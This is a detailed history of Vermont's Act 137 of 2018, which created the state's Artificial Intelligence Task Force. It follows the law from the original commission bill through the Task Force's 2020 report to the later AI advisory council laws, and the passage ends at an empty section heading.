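# Vermont Act 137 of 2018 and the Creation of the Vermont Artificial Intelligence Task Force

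## How a proposed AI commission became a temporary task force, 2017–2018

Vermont's Act 137 of 2018 created the Vermont Artificial Intelligence Task Force, a temporary body of 14 members. The legislature wanted the Task Force to study artificial intelligence (AI), meaning roughly computer systems that perform functions people associate with human reasoning. It also wanted a report on AI's benefits and risks, its use in state government and whether the state should regulate it. The Act put no duties on companies and set no rules for AI products. Rep. Brian Cina of Burlington introduced it as House bill H.378 in February 2017, and Governor Phil Scott signed it into law on May 21, 2018.

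Vermont's legislature, the General Assembly, has a 150-member House of Representatives and a 30-member Senate. A bill goes through three readings in each chamber. The first sends it to a committee, the second brings the committee's preferred text to the floor, and the third is the final vote. If the second chamber changes the text, the first must agree to the changes before the bill can go to the governor. Sessions last two years, and a bill that doesn't advance in the first year can still be considered in the second, as happened with H.378.

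Cina proposed an AI commission, but the legislature created a task force instead. In this history, a commission is a permanent body with continuing duties, while a task force is a temporary group that answers set questions by a set date. Ending a commission requires a new law, while a task force expires on its set date unless the legislature passes a law to keep it. A legislator who was unsure whether AI needed the state's attention could therefore vote for a task force at much lower risk.

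### The 2017 bill and its reception

The dated history in LegiScan's *An act relating to the creation of the Artificial Intelligence Task Force* (2018), a page from a service that tracks state bills, begins on February 22, 2017. On that day the House read H.378 for the first time and sent it to the Committee on Energy and Technology. Cina was the only sponsor. He was in his first term and belonged to the Vermont Progressive Party, a small party to the left of the Democrats. (LegiScan labels him a Democrat, but the Vermont press of the time put a "P" after his name.)

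The bill as introduced proposed a permanent commission of nine members. The commission would study how to divide rights and duties between humans and "artificial intelligence entities", and propose a code of ethics, a test for machine consciousness and incentives for AI businesses. John Walters, then political columnist of the Burlington weekly Seven Days, reported that it would also look for ways for AI to make state government more efficient. Cina told Walters that he wanted Vermont to become "a haven for the ethical development of artificial intelligence."

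From the start, the bill combined precautions (a code of ethics and a consciousness test) with industrial policy (incentives and a reputation as a haven), and the two aims were in tension. Its statement of purpose leaned toward industrial policy, since it referred to supporting the development of AI in the state. Cina's stated reason for acting early could serve either aim. He argued that AI was changing exponentially and unpredictably, so it was best "to get ahead of the curve." He did not expect the legislature to act in 2017 and hoped only to start a discussion.

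The first response came from the Vermont Republican Party. Its executive director, Jeff Bartley, put H.378 in "Looney Friday", an online roundup of bills by Progressives and Democrats that he considered silly. Bartley wrote of "I, Robot flashbacks" and added, "Seems like a good use of time funded by taxpayers." Walters fairly thought it a half-hearted swipe, but the joke included an objection that a permanent public body costs money, and in 2017 the bill's sponsor could not point to a problem in Vermont that it would solve. The only reader comment under the column, apparently sarcastic, made the same point in light of federal cuts to the state's budget.

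Walters asked Josh Bongard, a University of Vermont computer scientist who had long done research on AI, about the bill. Bongard said it was "absolutely" worthwhile to approach AI as a matter of policy and to help the public understand its dangers and opportunities. He was much less enthusiastic about the bill's more speculative tasks. He thought nobody needed to worry "anytime soon" about machines that were self-aware, had emotions or matched human intelligence. He said the field had made a major breakthrough in pattern recognition about ten years earlier but little progress in other areas in 70 years of work. He also hedged, because advances in AI had surprised researchers before.

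Bongard did not conclude from this that the ethical questions could wait. He compared them to the debate over animals, where society was gradually widening its "circle of empathy", and expected a similar debate once machines had all the properties that animals have. On this view, policy might be useful long before any machine was conscious. That argument supported a study much more strongly than a nine-member commission whose tasks included a consciousness test, and the legislature's later choices roughly reflected that difference.

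### The case for a study in early 2018

Nothing happened to the bill for eleven months. The hearing list in the Vermont Legislature's *An act relating to the creation of the Artificial Intelligence Task Force* (2018) starts on January 24, 2018, when Cina and Rebecca Wasserman, the legislative lawyer who worked on the text, presented H.378 to the House Committee on Energy and Technology. On February 14 the committee heard four outside witnesses: Bongard; Mark Combs, chief technology officer of the state's Agency of Digital Services; Bruce Duncan, managing director of the Terasem Movement Foundation; and Milo Cress, a student.

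Supporters argued that AI was already in use in Vermont, that legislators knew little about it, and that studying it early was better than reacting late.

Everyday evidence for the first premise was easy to find. VTDigger (2018), a Vermont news site, noted on March 2 that AI was already in smartphones and social media and was behind the development of self-driving vehicles. A less ordinary example impressed the committee: Bina48, an animatronic robot that simulates a mind from an individual's memories, attitudes, beliefs and mannerisms. Terasem, a non-profit research organization in the small town of Lincoln, had built the robot, and Duncan had taken it around the world to scientific conferences and public discussions. Rep. Robin Chesnut-Tangerman, a Progressive on the committee, told VTDigger he was stunned: "This was very advanced, very earth shattering and right here in Vermont."

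Bina48 shows that somebody in rural Vermont was working on an ambitious AI project, which most legislators evidently had not known, but it is not evidence that the state had an AI industry or that the robot had anything like a mind. VTDigger's account of the robot relies on its developer and on a legislator who had just heard the developer speak. Walters's column had described a foundation in Bristol, the town next to Lincoln, that hoped to achieve a kind of immortality by loading a person's "mindfile" into a machine. This was very probably Terasem too, and Bongard's doubts were about this sort of prospect. The House was fairly sure that Vermonters used AI but had little idea who was making it, and one goal of the proposed task force was to learn which Vermont companies might be working on AI products.

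That gap was the second premise, and Chesnut-Tangerman put it most plainly: "I feel like we're playing catch up." As he described the bill's purpose, the state needed "to know whether we need to be regulating" and did not yet need to regulate. This modest claim was hard to dispute, and it also addressed the fear that a study was itself a form of regulation. It did not resolve Bartley's complaint about public money, because ignorance justifies an inquiry only if the inquiry is worth what it costs. The House addressed that complaint when drafting the bill by making the body smaller, shorter-lived and cheaper.

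Cina told VTDigger that he had proposed the bill because AI posed risks, including surveillance, mass data collection and violence. He said a task force would "bring light" to AI work under way in Vermont and help educate the public about its uses. Duncan wrote in testimony that the state's residents and legislators "should be leading the debate" about making AI trustworthy, avoiding disastrous errors and designing the technology with ethics in mind. He had an interest in the matter, since his foundation was the kind of organization that such a body would study and perhaps promote. His testimony also called for a commission, which he thought should have high priority, but within two weeks the committee had settled on a task force instead.

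Planning ahead depends on forecasts, and the committee had just seen how widely they could differ. On February 21 it heard from Joe Segale, director of policy, planning and research at the state's Agency of Transportation, about self-driving vehicles. Segale reported that by conservative forecasts, 10 percent of cars on the road would drive themselves by the 2030s. Under more ambitious forecasts, shared automated vehicles would carry 95 percent of passenger miles by 2030. The first figure measures cars and the second measures miles, but a legislator could hardly plan for both. The gap could be a reason either to study the subject or to wait until the forecasts were closer together.

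Segale recommended that the committee develop legislation in 2019 to let companies test and deploy automated vehicles on Vermont's roads, and to let the state regulate them. This approach would address AI one application at a time, through the agency that already knew the field, without first settling the state's position on AI in general. It did not conflict with a task force, and nothing in the record suggests that Segale meant it as an alternative, but it shows that the state could also act early without a general inquiry.

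By then, Cina had also changed his position. He told VTDigger that the original idea had been to ask whether Vermont could become a place where people would want to come to develop AI. "But I think we need to learn more before we go down that road," he said. The narrower bill suited this position better than the original.

Cress attended Champlain Valley Union High School. The page for a Vermont Public radio discussion, *Can We Legislate Against Our Artificial Intelligence Fears* (2018), credits him with an important role in getting the bill through the House, but does not describe that role beyond his testimony, which the hearing list confirms. The March 30 broadcast also featured Cina and John Quinn, the state's secretary of digital services. The page still called the proposed body a commission, more than two weeks after the House had passed a bill for a task force. Press coverage that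 spring used both terms for the same body.

### From six members to 14

The House committee made the main cuts to the bill in the last week of February. Wasserman took members through an amendment on February 21, and the committee held its markup on February 27 to settle the bill's wording. Ted Brady, deputy secretary of the Agency of Commerce and Community Development, was a witness at the markup. A draft dated February 22 included a clause paying the expenses of the proposed body's members, but the clause was gone by February 27. The hearing list does not include a reason for the change, which may have been made to save money.

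A bill that the Senate took up later in the spring shows that leaving out compensation for Task Force members was a choice and not merely Vermont custom. On April 24, according to the Vermont Senate's *2018 Senate Journal April* (2018), senators considered both H.378, the AI bill, and a bill for a Restorative Justice Study Committee. Each body could meet at most ten times and would cease to exist around the middle of 2019. The restorative justice bill entitled members to compensation and expenses if they were not state employees and nobody else paid them for attending. The AI bill had no such clause and gave the Task Force only staff help from the Agency of Commerce.

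The House committee's version created a six-member task force to study artificial intelligence for a year and required it to meet first by August 1, 2018. Rep. Laura Sibilia of Dover took a draft to the House Committee on Government Operations on February 28. She presented the bill to the full House on March 2, and members agreed to the committee's text at second reading that day. The House passed the bill on March 13.

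| Version of H.378 | Body | Members | Lifetime |
|---|---|---|---|
| As introduced, February 2017 | Commission | 9 | Permanent |
| House text, March 2018 | Task force | 6 | About one year |
| Senate committee text, April 24, 2018 | Task force | 12 | Until June 30, 2019 |
| Senate text as passed, April 25, 2018 | Task force | 14 | Until June 30, 2019 |

In the Senate, the bill went to the Committee on Government Operations, which held four hearings on it between March 22 and April 18. Quinn appeared at three of them and Cina at two. On April 5 the committee also heard Michael Schirling, the secretary of commerce; Darlene Furey, who ran the Vermont chapter of the National Association of Social Workers; and Dan Smith, a consultant to the Joint Fiscal Office, the legislature's budget staff. The committee then replaced the House's text entirely. Its version called for 12 members, twice as many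 as the House's, and moved the deadline for the first meeting to October 1.

Some of the seats in the new text closely match the witness list. The secretaries of commerce and digital services each had a seat, Furey's chapter would choose the member with experience in ethics and human rights, and one seat was for a student. The Journal contains no explanation of how the committee chose the seats, so the match does not prove that the witnesses influenced it, but a committee is likely to think of an organization it has just heard from when it assigns seats.

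The Senate committee's text also kept some of Cina's original tasks in altered form and omitted others. In place of a code of ethics, it requested a proposal on responsible and ethical development. The task on government efficiency became a question about whether and how the state should use AI, with an analysis of the cost. The text replaced the goal of promoting business with a narrower request for advice on the "responsible growth" of emerging technology markets. It left out the consciousness test and the division of rights between humans and machines. Instead of creating a permanent commission, it required the Task Force to recommend whether the General Assembly should create one.

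Senator Alison Clarkson reported the bill to the full Senate on April 24, and senators agreed to the committee's text. The next day, before the final vote, Senator Tim Ashe, the chamber's president pro tempore, moved to replace the list of members. His list, printed in the Vermont Senate's *Journal of the Senate* (2018) for April 25, kept all 12 seats and added one for the secretary of transportation or a designee and one for an appointee of the Vermont Academy of Science and Engineering. The rest of the committee's text stayed the same. The Journal records no reason for either addition. Segale's testimony about self-driving vehicles may explain the transportation seat, though Segale had testified in the House, two months earlier.

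Senators agreed to the amendment and passed the bill, and the Journal records no roll call, in which the clerk writes down each member's vote. The same Journal does record roll calls that senators demanded on other bills. On April 24 the Senate voted 30 to 0 to advance a bill on domestic terrorism, and on April 25 it voted 29 to 0 for a bill on contraceptives. Nobody seems to have demanded a roll call on H.378, which suggests that the bill was not controversial enough for senators to want individual votes recorded.

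LegiScan's history lists no House roll call at second reading, at passage or at the final agreement with the Senate, probably because members voted by voice each time. It gives no vote counts, so it doesn't show how close the votes were or whether any Republicans, or anyone else, opposed the bill.

The House accepted all of the Senate's changes on May 1, so the 14-member version became final without a conference committee, the joint panel that settles disagreements between the chambers. The bill reached Governor Scott, a Republican, on May 16. The executive director of his party had mocked the first version the year before, but Scott signed the final one on May 21.

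## The Act's definition of AI, its questions and its members

Vermont's inquiry used three definitions of AI between 2017 and 2020. Cina's original bill defined it as technology that simulates human consciousness or shows conscious thought. Act 137 defined it as "models and systems performing functions generally associated with human intelligence." In its final report of January 2020, the Task Force adapted a definition from a group of experts who advised the European Commission.

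### Four programs under three definitions

Four familiar programs illustrate the differences. A spam filter sorts unwanted email from the rest, usually after learning from messages people have labelled. An older kind of chess program doesn't learn, but looks several moves ahead, assumes each player will choose the best reply (a method called minimax) and scores the resulting positions by rules a programmer wrote. A spreadsheet formula might add up a column of expenses. A present-day chatbot can hold a conversation, write a letter or fix a computer program. It runs on a model that learned to predict the next piece of a text.

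Under the 2017 bill, the spam filter, the chess program and the formula were not AI, because they neither think consciously nor imitate anyone who does. The chatbot is harder to classify because it writes in the first person and can describe feelings. Some readers might conclude that it simulates human consciousness, and others that it only imitates conversation. Cina's proposed commission would also have had to develop a test for machine consciousness. Until it finished that task, one of its hardest, it could not have known which systems its subject covered.

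The 2017 wording fit Bina48, the robot that simulates a person's mind, much better than it fit the phones, social media and self-driving vehicles that made AI a practical matter for the state. A commission that took it literally might have studied almost nothing that Vermonters used. By March 2018, VTDigger was describing AI roughly as "technology simulating human reasoning or consciousness." Reasoning is a much easier standard to meet, and the chess program arguably meets it.

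The Act defines AI by the work a system does, whether or not the system is conscious. A spam filter qualifies because identifying junk email takes judgment when a person does it, and a chess program qualifies because chess has long been a standard example of intellectual skill. A chatbot also qualifies. A spreadsheet formula that adds up a column is harder to classify. Clerks once did this by hand, and the job took some intelligence, but few people today would call a column total intelligent. The phrase "generally associated" makes the answer depend on public opinion, which changes as machines take over tasks. Legislators could read the phrase as covering nearly all software or only the software that still seems impressive.

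The European High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence tried to avoid relying on the word "intelligence." It started from a European Commission definition that referred to systems that "display intelligent behaviour" and was published on April 25, 2018, the same day the Vermont Senate passed H.378. The group's *A definition of AI* (2018), published that December, calls intelligence a vague concept in both machines and humans. The group preferred rationality, meaning the ability to choose the best action for reaching a goal, given certain criteria and limited resources. By its definition, an AI system has a complex goal, perceives its environment, interprets the data it collects, reasons about the results and decides what to do. Some AI systems also learn from the effects of their actions, but the definition does not require it.

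The group's running example is a machine that cleans a floor when the floor is dirty. A camera takes a picture, a reasoning module determines whether the floor needs cleaning, and if it does, a signal switches on a vacuum cleaner. A spreadsheet formula can handle a step as simple as the last one, such as flagging a budget line that has gone over its limit. But the machine must first interpret the picture, which it receives as a string of 0s and 1s. The formula has nothing to interpret, so on this account it is not AI. The spam filter and the chatbot qualify because they interpret ordinary language, and the chess program qualifies because the group counts search and planning as AI techniques. The group did not define "complex", so somebody could still argue that catching spam is too simple a goal. It called its own account "a very crude oversimplification."

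The Task Force kept the Act's general approach to defining AI. *Exploring Artificial Intelligence* (Slone, 2020), an article in the magazine Capitol Ideas, quotes the Task Force's version, which describes AI systems as "systems (usually software) capable of perceiving an environment" by acquiring data. This wording was more useful in a report to legislators than the Act's because it gave them some idea of how AI works. The Task Force could not amend the Act, but it did not need to, because the Act's definition had no legal consequences.

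### Why a loose definition did little harm

Act 137 gave no person or company a right or duty that depended on whether a program counted as AI. If the Task Force had studied ordinary software such as spreadsheets, it would only have lost time. By contrast, the European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, prohibits some uses of AI and sets requirements for others. Its rules for AI systems apply only to systems that meet its definition. The key condition is that a system infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs such as predictions, content or decisions. A company whose product meets the definition may have to pay for compliance, while people affected by a harmful product that the definition leaves out lose the law's protection.

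The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) uses 64 paragraphs to explain which systems count as AI. Spam filters that have learned from labelled email count, as do systems based on language models. The guidelines exclude standard spreadsheet software without AI features. They also exclude a minimax chess program, because it applies predefined rules and does not learn from data. The chess example is hard to reconcile with the rest of the guidelines, because minimax is a search method and they list search methods among AI techniques. The Commission also excludes very simple forecasts, such as predicting tomorrow's temperature from last week's average.

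Even at this length, the Commission declined to list every system that the definition covers or excludes. Its guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the law with final authority. The Commission also expects the vast majority of systems that meet the definition to face no requirements under the law.

The table applies each definition to the four programs. The last column is based on the Commission's guidelines, and the others are based on the wording of the definitions.

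| Program | 2017 bill | Act 137 | Expert group, 2018 | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spam filter trained on labelled email | Not AI | AI | AI | AI |
| Minimax chess program | Not AI | AI | AI | Not AI |
| Spreadsheet formula | Not AI | Arguable | Not AI | Not AI |
| Present-day chatbot | Arguable | AI | AI | AI |

For a study, a definition that is too narrow does more harm than one that is too broad, because the people doing the study may never look at what it leaves out. The legislature therefore improved the bill when it dropped consciousness from the definition, even though the replacement was vague. Still, the Act as passed allowed the Task Force only ten meetings, and a definition that might cover most software gave members little help in deciding what to skip. The same wording would also have worked badly in a later law regulating AI, because companies would need to know whether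 they had to comply.

### The questions in subsections (a) and (d)

Subsection (a) of the Act created the Task Force to investigate the field of AI and make recommendations on the responsible growth of the state's emerging technology markets, the use of AI in state government, and state regulation. Subsection (d) more specifically required it to study the benefits and risks of AI, whether and how state government should use it, the fiscal impact of that use, and whether the state needed to regulate the field.

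In March 2018, VTDigger reported that the six-member body in the House's version would recommend how the state should both regulate AI and promote emerging technology. The final Act instead asked whether the state should regulate AI. Because the Task Force could answer that Vermont needed no regulation, the bill's passage showed very little about what most legislators wanted the state to do.

The question about state government covered a wide range of uses, from software that advises an employee to software that acts alone. In an example the European Commission later gave, a recruitment system's output is a recommendation if a person evaluates the suggested candidate, but a decision if the employer applies it automatically. A state agency that used AI to handle applications for benefits would face the same choice, and mistakes would probably be harder to catch if no employee reviewed the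 results. The Act left the Task Force to work out which of these uses were acceptable.

The charge also combined market growth with oversight. There was a reasonable case for this, since deciding whether to regulate means weighing the burden on local businesses against the protection for everyone else, and a single body could consider both. However, people whose job is to help a market grow have a reason to play down its risks. Staff support also came from the Agency of Commerce, which works on economic development. The Act partly offset this by giving most of the seats to people outside state government, including a representative of a civil liberties group.

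### Advice without powers or pay

The Act let the Task Force give advice but not make rules, so its recommendations would take effect only if the legislature passed a law or an agency acted under powers it already had. The Task Force also could not compel anyone to testify or hand over documents, so companies working on AI in Vermont could decline to answer its questions. This limited what it could find out about these companies, even though the House had wanted a study partly to learn about them.

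The Act set aside no money for the work and had no clause on pay for members. The state's general law on pay for public boards, in Justia's *2017 Vermont Statutes* (2017), did not provide for it either. That law gave $50 a day to members of 20 named boards, except those who worked for the state or served because of their office. Members of other boards could receive the same amount only if an act of the General Assembly entitled them to it. The Task Force was not among the 20, and Act 137 included no such entitlement. The governor could authorize pay for temporary study commissions, but only for those created by executive order.

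Travel costs are less clear. The same law entitled members of "the boards and departments" to their actual and necessary expenses when official duties took them away from home or office. It did not specify whether this included a temporary study group. The House committee removed the expenses clause, which suggests it did not expect the state to pay, but the general rule may still have given Task Force members a claim.

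The legislature saved very little by leaving out pay for members. Ten of the 14 seats were for people other than the four state officials, so paying them $50 per meeting would have cost at most $5,000 over ten meetings. The omission probably mattered more to the members. State officials could attend as part of their jobs, but a member from outside government might have to give up a day's wages. When the legislature later created Vermont's AI Advisory Council, it included a reimbursement clause for members who are not state employees and are not otherwise compensated, according to the statute as published by FindLaw.

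### The 14 seats

Four of the 14 seats went to state officials, among them the secretaries of commerce, digital services and transportation, who could each send a designee. Academics had two seats. The other eight went to:

- a representative of organized labor
- a representative of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) of Vermont, a civil liberties group
- a member from the judiciary's side
- a member with experience in ethics and human rights, whom the Vermont chapter of the National Association of Social Workers appointed
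- a representative of the engineering profession
- an appointee of the Vermont Academy of Science and Engineering
- a representative of medicine
- a student

The task force was a broad group for a state study of a technical subject. Members from labor and the ACLU could raise the effects of AI on jobs and civil liberties, which a panel of engineers might have treated as secondary. But members with such different backgrounds would need some of their few meetings to reach a common understanding of the technology.

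The Act reserved no seat for an AI company, so businesses that might face regulation had no guaranteed say in whether the Task Force recommended it. People who worked in the technology industry could still fill the engineering and science seats. Without a reserved industry seat, the Task Force had to rely on invited witnesses for much of its knowledge of commercial AI, and it could not require them to come.

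The Act did not reserve a seat for a legislator, but the Task Force had one because the social workers' chapter appointed Cina, the bill's sponsor. Without that appointment, he would have had no formal part in the inquiry. His presence gave the Task Force a direct link to the House, where any recommendation for a new law would need support.

Cina was one of five members who had testified on H.378, according to the Vermont Legislature's witness list. The other four were Milo Cress, the student; Mark Combs of the Agency of Digital Services; Joe Segale of the Agency of Transportation; and Michael Schirling, the secretary of commerce. Combs apparently served as the designee of John Quinn, the secretary of digital services.

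More than a third of the members therefore knew the bill's history before they started. They may not all have supported it, since the witness list does not record who was for or against the bill, and Combs, Segale and Schirling had appeared as officials of agencies that the inquiry would affect. Cina was in a more delicate position because he had proposed a permanent AI commission in 2017 and now had to help advise the legislature on whether to create one.

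## The reporting deadlines, their extension and the answers delivered

Act 137 gave the Task Force about nine months. It had to hold its first meeting by October 1, 2018, update the legislature by February 15, 2019, and submit its final report by June 30, 2019, the day it was set to expire. It could meet at most ten times. The reports were to go to the two committees that had shaped H.378, the Senate Committee on Government Operations and the House Committee on Energy and Technology.

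Vermont's legislature usually sits from January until May or June. Legislators would receive a mid-February update while they could still change the law, but a final report at the end of June would probably arrive after they had adjourned. By the time they returned in January, the Task Force would no longer exist to answer questions about the report.

### Half the meetings gone by February

The Agency of Commerce called the first meeting for September 4, 2018, almost four weeks ahead of the deadline. The members then met monthly, according to StateScoop's *Vermont calls for AI 'code of ethics'*. At that rate, ten meetings would last from September through June, so the Task Force was on schedule. But by the February update, it had spent most of its five meetings learning the subject, and the update warned that virtually no time was left for the public.

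The final report had to contain five items, and the Task Force had five meetings left. Giving one meeting to each item would have left none for hearing witnesses or agreeing on a text. The members were partly responsible, since they had decided how to use the first five meetings. Still, members from such different backgrounds could hardly take a position on regulating AI before they understood it.

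The Task Force asked for 15 meetings in all and three more months, until September 30, 2019, so that it could include the public. Cina had wanted the inquiry to educate Vermonters, and public sessions were one of the few ways to hear from local companies.

### What Act 61 changed

The legislature gave the Task Force more than it had requested in Act 61, a law on boards and commissions. Governor Scott signed the act on June 17, 2019, 13 days before the Task Force would have expired.

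| | Act 137 | Task Force's request | Act 61 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meetings allowed | 10 | 15 | 15, not counting public hearings |
| Final report due | June 30, 2019 | September 30, 2019 | January 15, 2020 |
| Sunset | June 30, 2019 | September 30, 2019 | January 15, 2020 |

Act 61 addressed the problem in the update by exempting public hearings from the limit of 15 meetings. If hearings had counted toward the limit, each one would have left the members with one fewer working meeting, giving them a reason to hold few hearings.

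The Vermont Agency of Commerce and Community Development's web page on the inquiry, *Artificial Intelligence Task Force*, gives the amended terms, under which the members "will meet not more than 15 times" and must submit the final report "on or before January 15, 2020." The page leaves out the exception for hearings.

The new date was three and a half months later than the Task Force had asked for. Legislators may have chosen it because no one would have acted on a September report until January. A mid-January report would arrive at the start of the 2020 session, when members could still turn its recommendations into bills, so the later date delayed the legislature's work very little. The Task Force's other weakness remained, because its report was still due on the day it expired.

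### The five answers

The Task Force delivered its report on January 15, 2020. Bonette's article for Dartmouth College's engineering school, *Vermont Releases Report by Nation's First State-Led AI Taskforce*, describes a 35-page document whose main recommendation was a permanent commission on AI. The table compares the five items the law required with what the Task Force provided.

| Required content | Task Force's answer |
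|---|---|
| AI in Vermont | A summary of its development and use in the state |
| A definition of AI | A general definition, adapted from the European expert group's |
| Regulation, if needed | No new, specific rules yet, though a majority of members expected a need for them later |
| Responsible and ethical development | A code of ethics, with no means of enforcement |
| Whether to create a permanent commission | Yes |

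The Task Force's answer on regulation was a qualified no, since a majority expected regulation to be needed later. StateScoop reported that members thought regulating the technology itself would have unintended consequences. That concern fits the breadth of the subject, because a rule covering everything the Task Force called AI would have applied to spam filters as well as to systems that could do real damage. It is a much weaker argument against rules for particular uses, such as medical advice or hiring, where legislators can identify the harm they want to prevent.

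Vermont has since prohibited therapy by AI alone through Act 156 of 2026, according to *Vermont bans AI only therapy and tightens data broker rules*, an article on the marketing news site PPC Land. The attorney general can enforce the ban under the state's Consumer Protection Act, and private parties can sue. A licensed mental health professional who breaks it also commits unprofessional conduct. The ban bears out the majority's expectation and is consistent with the Task Force's objection to regulating the technology as such, because other uses of the same software remain legal.

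In 2020, the state could adopt the code of ethics more quickly than a law and revise it more easily. Members also hoped the code would make Vermont a national leader, an ambition that recalls Cina's "haven" of 2017. But organizations would face no penalty for ignoring the code, so it would mostly influence those that already wanted to act responsibly. It offered very little protection against careless or dishonest companies, and the Task Force recommended no new rules to fill that gap.

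The Task Force recommended a commission, which H.378 had originally proposed. According to Bonette's article, the commission would support the development of AI and propose policies to make that development responsible. Cina had sponsored H.378, so his support for the commission is weak evidence that the inquiry changed anyone's mind. The other members had not sponsored the bill, but after spending 16 months on the subject, they may well have been inclined to favor further study.

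The Vermont General Assembly's *H.920* (2020), a bill based on the report, says the Task Force also recommended promoting growth through state investment in education, outreach and training, and in economic incentives and public-private partnerships. On incentives, too, the Task Force returned to Cina's original bill.

### What went unanswered

Act 137 required the Task Force to study the use of AI in state government and its fiscal impact, but did not require the final report to cover either subject. The Task Force completed all five items required for the report but left the legislature's questions on those two subjects open.

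The Joint Fiscal Office said it was too early to estimate the fiscal impact. This was reasonable because the cost of AI in state government depends on which systems the agencies buy, how many employees use them and how much work the systems save. The Task Force had not yet settled which uses the agencies should adopt.

The second gap mattered more because agencies adopted AI without waiting for an answer. The Agency of Transportation used AI to recognize road signs in 2020, the year of the report, according to a timeline that two members of Vermont's later AI council showed legislators. Sign recognition is fairly harmless and a good candidate for a list of approved uses, but the agency had to judge that for itself. An agency with a riskier project, such as software that helps decide who receives benefits, would have had to do the same.

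Six years later, Governor Scott put much the same question to a new group, the Vermont Artificial Intelligence Economic Taskforce, which he created by executive order on May 18, 2026. *A new body will recommend how state government and Vermont businesses could adopt AI* (Weinstein, 2026) reported that the taskforce's first assignment was to present up to five recommendations within 90 days on how state government could adopt AI to serve the public better. The chair, gas utility executive Neale Lunderville, told Weinstein, "We need to really understand (AI) before we can make smart decisions about it." Legislators had made almost the same argument for H.378 in 2018.

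By then, state employees already had ChatVT, an AI tool that the Agency of Digital Services cited to Weinstein as a success, and another for processing invoices. The new group also had a more openly economic purpose than the 2018 Task Force. It was to examine AI's effects on each sector of Vermont's economy and propose "workforce, investment, and policy actions," according to VermontBiz's *Governor Scott establishes Vermont AI Economic Taskforce*. Its members were to include the secretaries of commerce and digital services and leaders from various industries.

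### The commission bills of 2020

Cina tried to turn the recommendations into law within a month of the report. He was the only sponsor of H.921, the Vermont General Assembly's *An act relating to the Artificial Intelligence Commission and code of ethics* (2020), which contains only a statement of purpose. The bill would have created the commission and adopted a code of ethics "to guide the Commission." This was a narrower use for the code than StateScoop had described, since a code that guides a commission does not directly address the companies and agencies that use AI. Cina and Rep. Jean O'Sullivan, also of Burlington, sponsored H.920, which covered the investments and incentives.

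Both were short-form bills, which in Vermont state a purpose and leave the legal text for later. A committee would have had to write that text before passing either bill. For H.921, that meant deciding on the commission's members, powers and cost.

Neither bill got that far. H.921 had its first reading on February 11, 2020, and died in the House Committee on Energy and Technology, according to LegiScan's *Bill Text* (2020). Two days after the reading, Rep. Robin Chesnut-Tangerman, who had spoken in support of the Task Force in 2018, moved to transfer H.920 to the Committee on Commerce and Economic Development. The House agreed, and LegiScan lists no further action on that bill. The transfer suggests that members saw incentives as a business matter to be handled apart from the commission.

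LegiScan gives no reason for either failure. The COVID-19 pandemic reached Vermont in March and disrupted the rest of the session. Unfinished bills could not carry over because it was the second year of a two-year term. The timing probably hurt both bills, but they were also late and undrafted, and the Task Force no longer existed to argue for them.

### H.410 and a narrower body

The commission was proposed again in the next legislature, as H.410. Cina was again the lead sponsor, and one of his three co-sponsors was Rep. Laura Sibilia, who had presented H.378 to the House in 2018. The Vermont General Assembly's *H.410 (Act 132)* (2022) lists at least three former Task Force members among the witnesses heard by the House Committee on Energy and Technology: Cina, Mark Combs of the Agency of Digital Services and John Dooley, whom it identifies as a former member. The Task Force had expired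 on the day it reported, and their testimony partly made up for that.

The House passed the bill unanimously. In *AI Bill moves to VT Senate*, a statement from VPIRG, a public interest group that supported the bill, Cina said that the committee had spent a year on testimony and had combined H.410 with another bill, H.263. He said that the result addressed "many of the recommendations" of the Task Force. It did not address all of them, and the commission had a narrower role. *Vermont Bill Could Create a Permanent AI Commission* (Maruri, 2022) traced the idea of a commission to the Task Force's report but described a body that would oversee and support state agencies' responsible use of AI, while the commission in the report would have dealt with AI's development more generally.

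The bill became narrower again before Scott approved it on May 24, 2022, as Act 132. In place of a permanent, independent commission, the law created a Division of Artificial Intelligence, with a director, to review the AI systems that state government develops, uses or buys. It also created an Artificial Intelligence Advisory Council to advise the director. The division gave Vermont staff with continuing responsibility for AI, which an unpaid study group could not provide. The council looked more like the Task Force, because it could only advise and the law limited it to 12 meetings by the end of January 2024 and set a date for it to expire.

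Much of the council's work addressed the question about state agencies that the Task Force had left open. Davis and Raiche (2025) listed the council's documents in *AI Council Update*, a presentation to the legislature's Joint IT Oversight Committee. A 2023 code of ethics set out a framework for appropriate and inappropriate uses of AI. Guidelines in 2024 added a procedure for assessing a system's impact and a standard notice, which they compared to a nutrition label, for systems that make decisions. A third document applied the code and the guidelines to state employees' use of generative AI, which produces text or images. Agencies can use these rules to judge a proposed use, so the rules will probably stay useful longer than a list of approved uses written in 2020 would have.

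Davis and Raiche also reported more than 500 weekly users of ChatVT and more than 300 trained employees. These figures show that state employees had taken up AI, but they don't measure whether their services had improved or whether the code had stopped any harmful use.

### H.814 and the council in 2026

When Davis and Raiche spoke in September 2025, the council had ten seats, one of them vacant, and less than two years left. It wanted more members and an extension, either until 2030 or with automatic renewal. It also asked whether legislators saw it "having a regulatory role in the future."

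H.814 gave the council the members and the first of the two extensions. Scott signed the bill on May 18, 2026, the day he created his economic taskforce, and it took effect immediately as Act 101. Much of the Vermont General Assembly's *An act relating to neurological rights and the use of artificial intelligence* (2026) concerns matters other than the council. It recognizes rights such as the privacy of neural data and protection from unauthorized manipulation of brain activity, but it contains no penalties for violating them and leaves the council to propose protections and definitions.

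Act 101 moved the council's sunset from June 30, 2027, to June 30, 2030, but gave it no power to regulate. The act added four seats: one each for health care and public education, one for the state treasurer and one for an expert appointed by the governor. It also transferred the choice of the member with experience in ethics and human rights from the governor to the Vermont chapter of the National Association of Social Workers, which had filled the equivalent seat on the Task Force.

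A month later, Act 156, the law on AI therapy, gave the council two more members, both officials who oversee licensed professions. The current statute, in the Vermont General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Advisory Council*, gives the council 16 seats and allows it to meet up to once a month. Act 156 also requires the council to report in January 2027.

The council's report under Act 101 is due on January 15, 2027, exactly seven years after the Task Force's. Besides neurological rights, it must cover the use of generative AI by regulated professions and the use of AI in health insurers' reviews of whether to pay for care. The council must also identify any reasons for "further delaying or removing" its own sunset, so the legislature is again asking a temporary body whether Vermont needs a permanent one.

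## Whether Vermont was the first state, and why it acted early

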